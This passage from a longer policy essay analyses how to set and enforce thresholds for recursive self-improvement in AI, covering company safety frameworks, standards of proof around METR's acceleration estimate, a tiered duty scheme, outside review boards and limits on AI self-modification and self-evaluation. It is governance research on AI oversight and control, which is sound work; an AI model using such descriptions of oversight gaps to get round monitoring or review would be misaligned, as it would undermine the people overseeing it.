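One remedy is to choose a conspicuous line early and deter people from crossing it, for example by giving someone else the power to enforce it. People call such a line a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling. It can be worth defending even if its position is arbitrary, because anyone who gives it up may not find an equally good place to stop later.

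Over four rewordings, Anthropic's threshold for AI R&D has moved from the ability to replace one junior researcher to the ability to replace the whole research staff. The reason could be growing familiarity with capable models or a better understanding of which abilities are dangerous, but the record isn't enough to tell.

### Rules, standards and judges

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes legal rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a court decides what was required after people have acted. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are more likely to do what the law intends if they can cheaply work out what it requires.

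Judged only by the effort they take, standards seem to suit AI research better than detailed rules. A detailed rule is worth writing when thousands of people will use it, but only a few companies are close to automating their research. The technology also changes so quickly that a rule can become obsolete within a year or two.

However, Kaplow's standards have an independent adjudicator, such as a court, while in most safety frameworks the company that would have to slow down also decides what "significant" means. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, pointed out that AI companies had largely defined the risk thresholds that their own models were starting to approach.

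Standards can still be useful when a regulator does not know what precautions cost. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* analyses a regulator who watches what companies do first, infers their costs and then sets a more suitable requirement. Companies that guessed wrong must then pay to adjust, so standards are more attractive when adjustment is cheap. Adjustment may be harder in AI, because a developer that learns after training that it needed much stronger security cannot recover a model that somebody has already stolen.

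Anthropic used this kind of discretion when it followed up only the more worried answers in its staff survey. METR still considered the risk low, so the case does not show that discretion led to a dangerous decision. But a company can also have a reason to want its progress to look fast. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) notes that Anthropic had this reason because it was about to go public when METR reported its acceleration.

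### A signal that rivals share

Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. A retreating army might make its stand at a river, for instance. Both sides can see the river, and if the army gives it up, neither side knows where the retreat will end.

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear weapons, which no country had used in war since 1945. Their destructive power does not fully explain this restraint. According to *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, by the end of the Eisenhower administration engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional ones. Some military planners thought the taboo should not apply to these "little" weapons, but it covered them too.

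The same argument helped stop the neutron bomb, which was designed to kill people without doing great damage to buildings. Isegoria's *The most spectacular event of the past half century* (2026) reprints a passage in which Schelling describes the fear that even a small or "benign" nuclear weapon would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. The Carter administration did not go ahead with the bomb.

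The nuclear case shows that a line can hold across a continuum of destructive power if everyone can see the difference it marks and people count even small crossings. A doubled rate of AI progress is much harder to see, because outsiders can't observe it directly. Two is a round number, but three would serve about as well. OpenAI's June definition of RSI also blurred the line, much as opponents of the neutron bomb feared that weapon would, by putting ordinary coding assistance on the same side as AI that builds its successor.

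A shared signal matters most when companies would stop together but not alone. Conitzer also analyses the decision to start RSI as a game in which another party faces the same choice. A simple game of this type shows what a signal can do. Suppose each of two companies gets a payoff of 3 if both pause, 2 if it alone carries on, 1 if both carry on and 0 if it alone pauses. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability p, its expected payoffs are:

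- 3p from pausing
- 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from carrying on

A company should pause only if p is greater than one half. If both companies have accepted the same public trigger, each has good reason to expect the other to pause. If one uses a doubling and the other a fivefold increase, the first to cross its own threshold has little reason to expect the other to pause with it. Both may then carry on, even though both would prefer a joint pause. A signal can't solve every version of the problem. If carrying on alone had a payoff of 4, each company would do better to carry on whatever it expected its rival to do.

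Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different thresholds for AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It is therefore well established that no shared signal exists, but the claim that gradual definitions destroyed one is conjecture. AI companies never had a common trigger for a pause, and even OpenAI and Microsoft could not keep a workable definition of AGI in their contract.

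### "It is already happening"

凤凰网 reports that the head of Google DeepMind said in late November that Google had got recursive self-improvement working internally, with one generation of AI helping to design, develop and test the next. The article then reassures readers that leading companies have only sped up research, with humans still in the loop, and lists three barriers to an intelligence explosion, including the time needed to train models and build data centres.

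Both statements may be true, but together they invite the bad argument that RSI is safe because it has happened and nothing terrible followed. The argument starts with the wide meaning of RSI and concludes with the strict one. *Recursive self-improvement is three different things* objects to this ambiguity and separates at least three processes that differ in speed, in how easily people can observe them and in what they imply for governance. The one it describes as already happening is improvement in the software around a model, which can make the same model more useful without retraining it.

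Saying that RSI is "already happening" does not always reassure people. invertedpassion argues that a "crude form" of it is already happening and expects companies to scale it up greatly. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) uses similar evidence to call for more human control. It defines RSI by the absence of human involvement and says that AI companies are "well on the road" to it, acknowledging the trend without declaring that the threshold has been crossed. There is no good evidence that describing RSI as "already happening" has delayed any particular safeguard.

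### The case for a scale

A single threshold also has problems. The profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was fairly exact but did not measure intelligence, and compute limits become less meaningful as algorithms improve. Developers can also stay just under an exact threshold. For example, a company could avoid California's rules for frontier models by planning a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

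Companies can abandon safety thresholds for reasons unrelated to vagueness. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause because of competitors, and a sharper definition of dangerous research automation would not have removed that pressure. Gradual definitions therefore look like a smaller part of the problem than competition, at least in the best-documented case of a company weakening its commitments.

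The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* predicts that recursive self-improvement (RSI) will come through compounding improvements in models, tools and the systems that connect them, rather than through a single breakthrough. If so, a tripwire set for the start of RSI might never trigger. Companies could truthfully deny that full RSI had arrived even as AI took over a little more of the research each month.

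A scale lets people respond in stages. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams in a government-run AGI project report to its leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for a pause, so leaders would have some warning before they had to decide whether to pause.

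These reporting triggers have different effects when progress accelerates. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so testing at every doubling means a test about every 3.8 months. If progress were twice as fast, the interval would fall to 1.9 months. A quarterly schedule would not change, so each report would have to cover twice as much progress.

### How much proof to require

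Even an exact threshold doesn't specify how sure someone must be that a model has crossed it. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, while the threshold is 2. If we treat this estimate as a rough probability distribution centred on 1.9, with a wider spread above than below, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2.

The table shows how three standards of proof would apply to the same threshold, assuming that the uncertainty remains a roughly constant percentage of the estimate as the estimate rises.

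| When the company must act | Estimate at which the rule applies | Applies at 1.9? |
|---|---|---|
| Unless it can rule out a crossing with 95 percent confidence | About 1.5 | Yes |
| If a crossing is more likely than not | 2 | No |
| Only if it has shown a crossing with 95 percent confidence | About 2.5 | No |

All three policies could have a stated threshold of 2, but the strictest would take effect at roughly 1.5 and the loosest at roughly 2.5. The difference could have mattered in 2026. Anthropic reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR published its estimate, so the strictest policy would probably have applied by then.

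The right standard depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the chance that the company has crossed the line, acting makes sense when:

p × cost of missing a crossing > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If the chance that a threshold has been crossed is 40 percent, action is justified when missing the crossing would be at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At 5 percent, it would have to be at least 19 times as bad. Someone who thinks uncontrolled self-improvement could cause a catastrophe may accept that ratio easily if the response is better security or an outside review. A long halt to development would do far more harm if the alarm were false, so it might justify a higher standard of proof.

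The standard also affects whether a company gains from good measurement. Suppose better data halve the uncertainty. The strictest rule would apply at about 1.7 instead of 1.5, so the company could continue for longer by producing clearer evidence. The loosest rule would apply at about 2.2 instead of 2.5, so the company would benefit from keeping the evidence unclear. This difference is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company, especially when it holds most of the data.

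### Margins and fixed baselines

A safety margin can have much the same effect as a strict standard of proof. If the threshold is 2, a company that acts when its estimate reaches 1.5 gets roughly the same result as one that acts unless it can rule out having crossed 2. The margin is easier for outsiders to check because they only have to compare two numbers.

But a margin that covers measurement error may not leave enough time to prepare. The published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose from at least 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks. If a security upgrade takes six months, the company would need to start it well before the uncertainty about its current models became a problem.

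A fixed baseline prevents a company from measuring each model only against the last, but someone has to preserve it. OpenAI defines its High threshold relative to how its researchers worked in 2024. As people get used to AI tools, it will become harder to find researchers who can show how long the work takes without them. Companies could record those times now and keep the tasks for later comparisons. They would need to keep some of the tasks out of training, since a model that had seen them could appear to speed up research more than it did.

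### Five tiers

虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"), a Chinese column from July 2026, proposes a graded response to recursive self-improvement, with stricter duties as AI takes over more steps of the self-improvement loop. It objects that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals focus on what models can do and on catastrophic risk, without separating those steps.

| Tier | What AI does | What the developer must do |
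|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists with ordinary research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolate the system and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limit its access to resources and submit to outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | Obtain a special licence and accept continuous audits |
| 5 | Achieves full RSI | Avoid all unsupervised development; experiments need the highest security and joint international assessment |

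The scheme would already have consequences. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms using a score people defined, seems to belong in the second tier. The Claude agents that proposed and tested their own hypotheses in Anthropic's safety experiment come close to the third. A policy whose only threshold is full RSI would require nothing in either case.

Tiers may also reduce the incentive to deny a crossing. A company loses much less by admitting a crossing if it then has to keep better logs than if it has to stop development. But five tiers need four boundaries, and each can raise the sorites problem again. The word "most" is as ambiguous as the 50 percent in RAND's trigger for revising government plans. Ginns and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI leads 26 percent of its AI R&D work, which is below half, but another company might count the same work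 differently.

The column also compares raising precautions step by step to building up a dam as the water rises, which works only if the water rises slowly and somebody is watching. RSI could make new dangers appear faster while automation makes people less likely to notice them. The lower tiers therefore can't replace the prohibition at the top, which governments would have to agree on before anyone reached that tier.

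Besides the tiers, 虎嗅网 proposes four "gates" that restrict an AI system's self-modification, its access to key resources, its role in evaluation and the deployment of its work. Under the evaluation gate, no single system could propose a change, make it and judge the result. People would have to approve every major change before deployment. Developers would also have to keep tamper-proof logs, report anomalies promptly and carry liability insurance matched to their tier.

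### Outside judges

An outside judge can address the conflict of interest that remains even when a threshold is a precise number. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts for a government-run project. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or reject training new models and expanding a system's permissions. A risk monitoring team, separate from the project's managers, would estimate the chance of catastrophe.

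A board can act only on the information it receives, so Hastings-Woodhouse also wants protected channels for dissent and an emergency reporting system. The precedent is CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to alert the president to urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff at an AI company might notice a dangerous change days before a scheduled report, but an emergency report helps only if someone who receives it can stop the work.

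METR's investigation of Anthropic provided much of the outside scrutiny. METR could disagree with the company in public, but it had no authority to impose a safeguard or publish the redacted evidence. Salvaggio also describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, although METR's objections to Anthropic's wording suggest that this need not happen. A legal right to inspect the evidence would reduce that dependence.

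### Lines at a change of kind

Some thresholds are easier to defend because they mark a change in whether people or AI systems do the work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a call from international scientists for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval. A ban on self-improvement with no human approval sets a clearer limit than a rule requiring some unspecified amount of human review, which could weaken a little every year.

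A useful rule would require the reviewer to understand the change and have the power to reject it, so that approval doesn't become a formality. It would also require testing this by inserting faults and counting how many the reviewer catches. That brings back a numerical threshold, but this one applies directly to oversight.

Scribner reported in September that, according to an employee, OpenAI had largely automated the training of experimental models, while people still directed the experiments. A rule that required only "human involvement" would be met even if people chose every research question but reviewed none of the results.

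The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is trying to determine where such lines should go. Its project, which has an initial grant of $875,000, aims to identify usable risk thresholds, ways to monitor AI systems and steps for escalating concerns. Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, also co-wrote "How to Say No to the Next AI Release". In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

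The focus on configurations is useful because the same model might suggest code to an engineer in one setup and train its successor, test it and approve it for use in another. The model would get the same benchmark score in both cases, but a threshold based on permissions could distinguish them. An auditor could check those permissions without estimating how much AI had accelerated research.

According to 凤凰网, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on Congress in late November to impose a freeze of 60 to 90 days on newly trained breakthrough models, during which companies could not use them for RSI research on the next generation. The freeze would begin when training ends, which is much easier to identify than the start of an intelligence explosion. If every generation qualified as a breakthrough, the freeze would also set a minimum generation time in Ord's model. Even with instant training, a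 company could complete only about four to six generations a year.

The freeze would rule out an infinitely fast intelligence explosion, though each generation could still bring a large improvement. Its effect also depends on what counts as a "breakthrough". If a company could avoid the freeze by releasing many small updates, none of which qualified, the sorites problem would return. Applying the freeze to every model used for AI research would close that gap, but would also delay many harmless updates. Another option would be a fixed limit on total improvement since the last frozen model, provided the company could not reset the baseline with each update.
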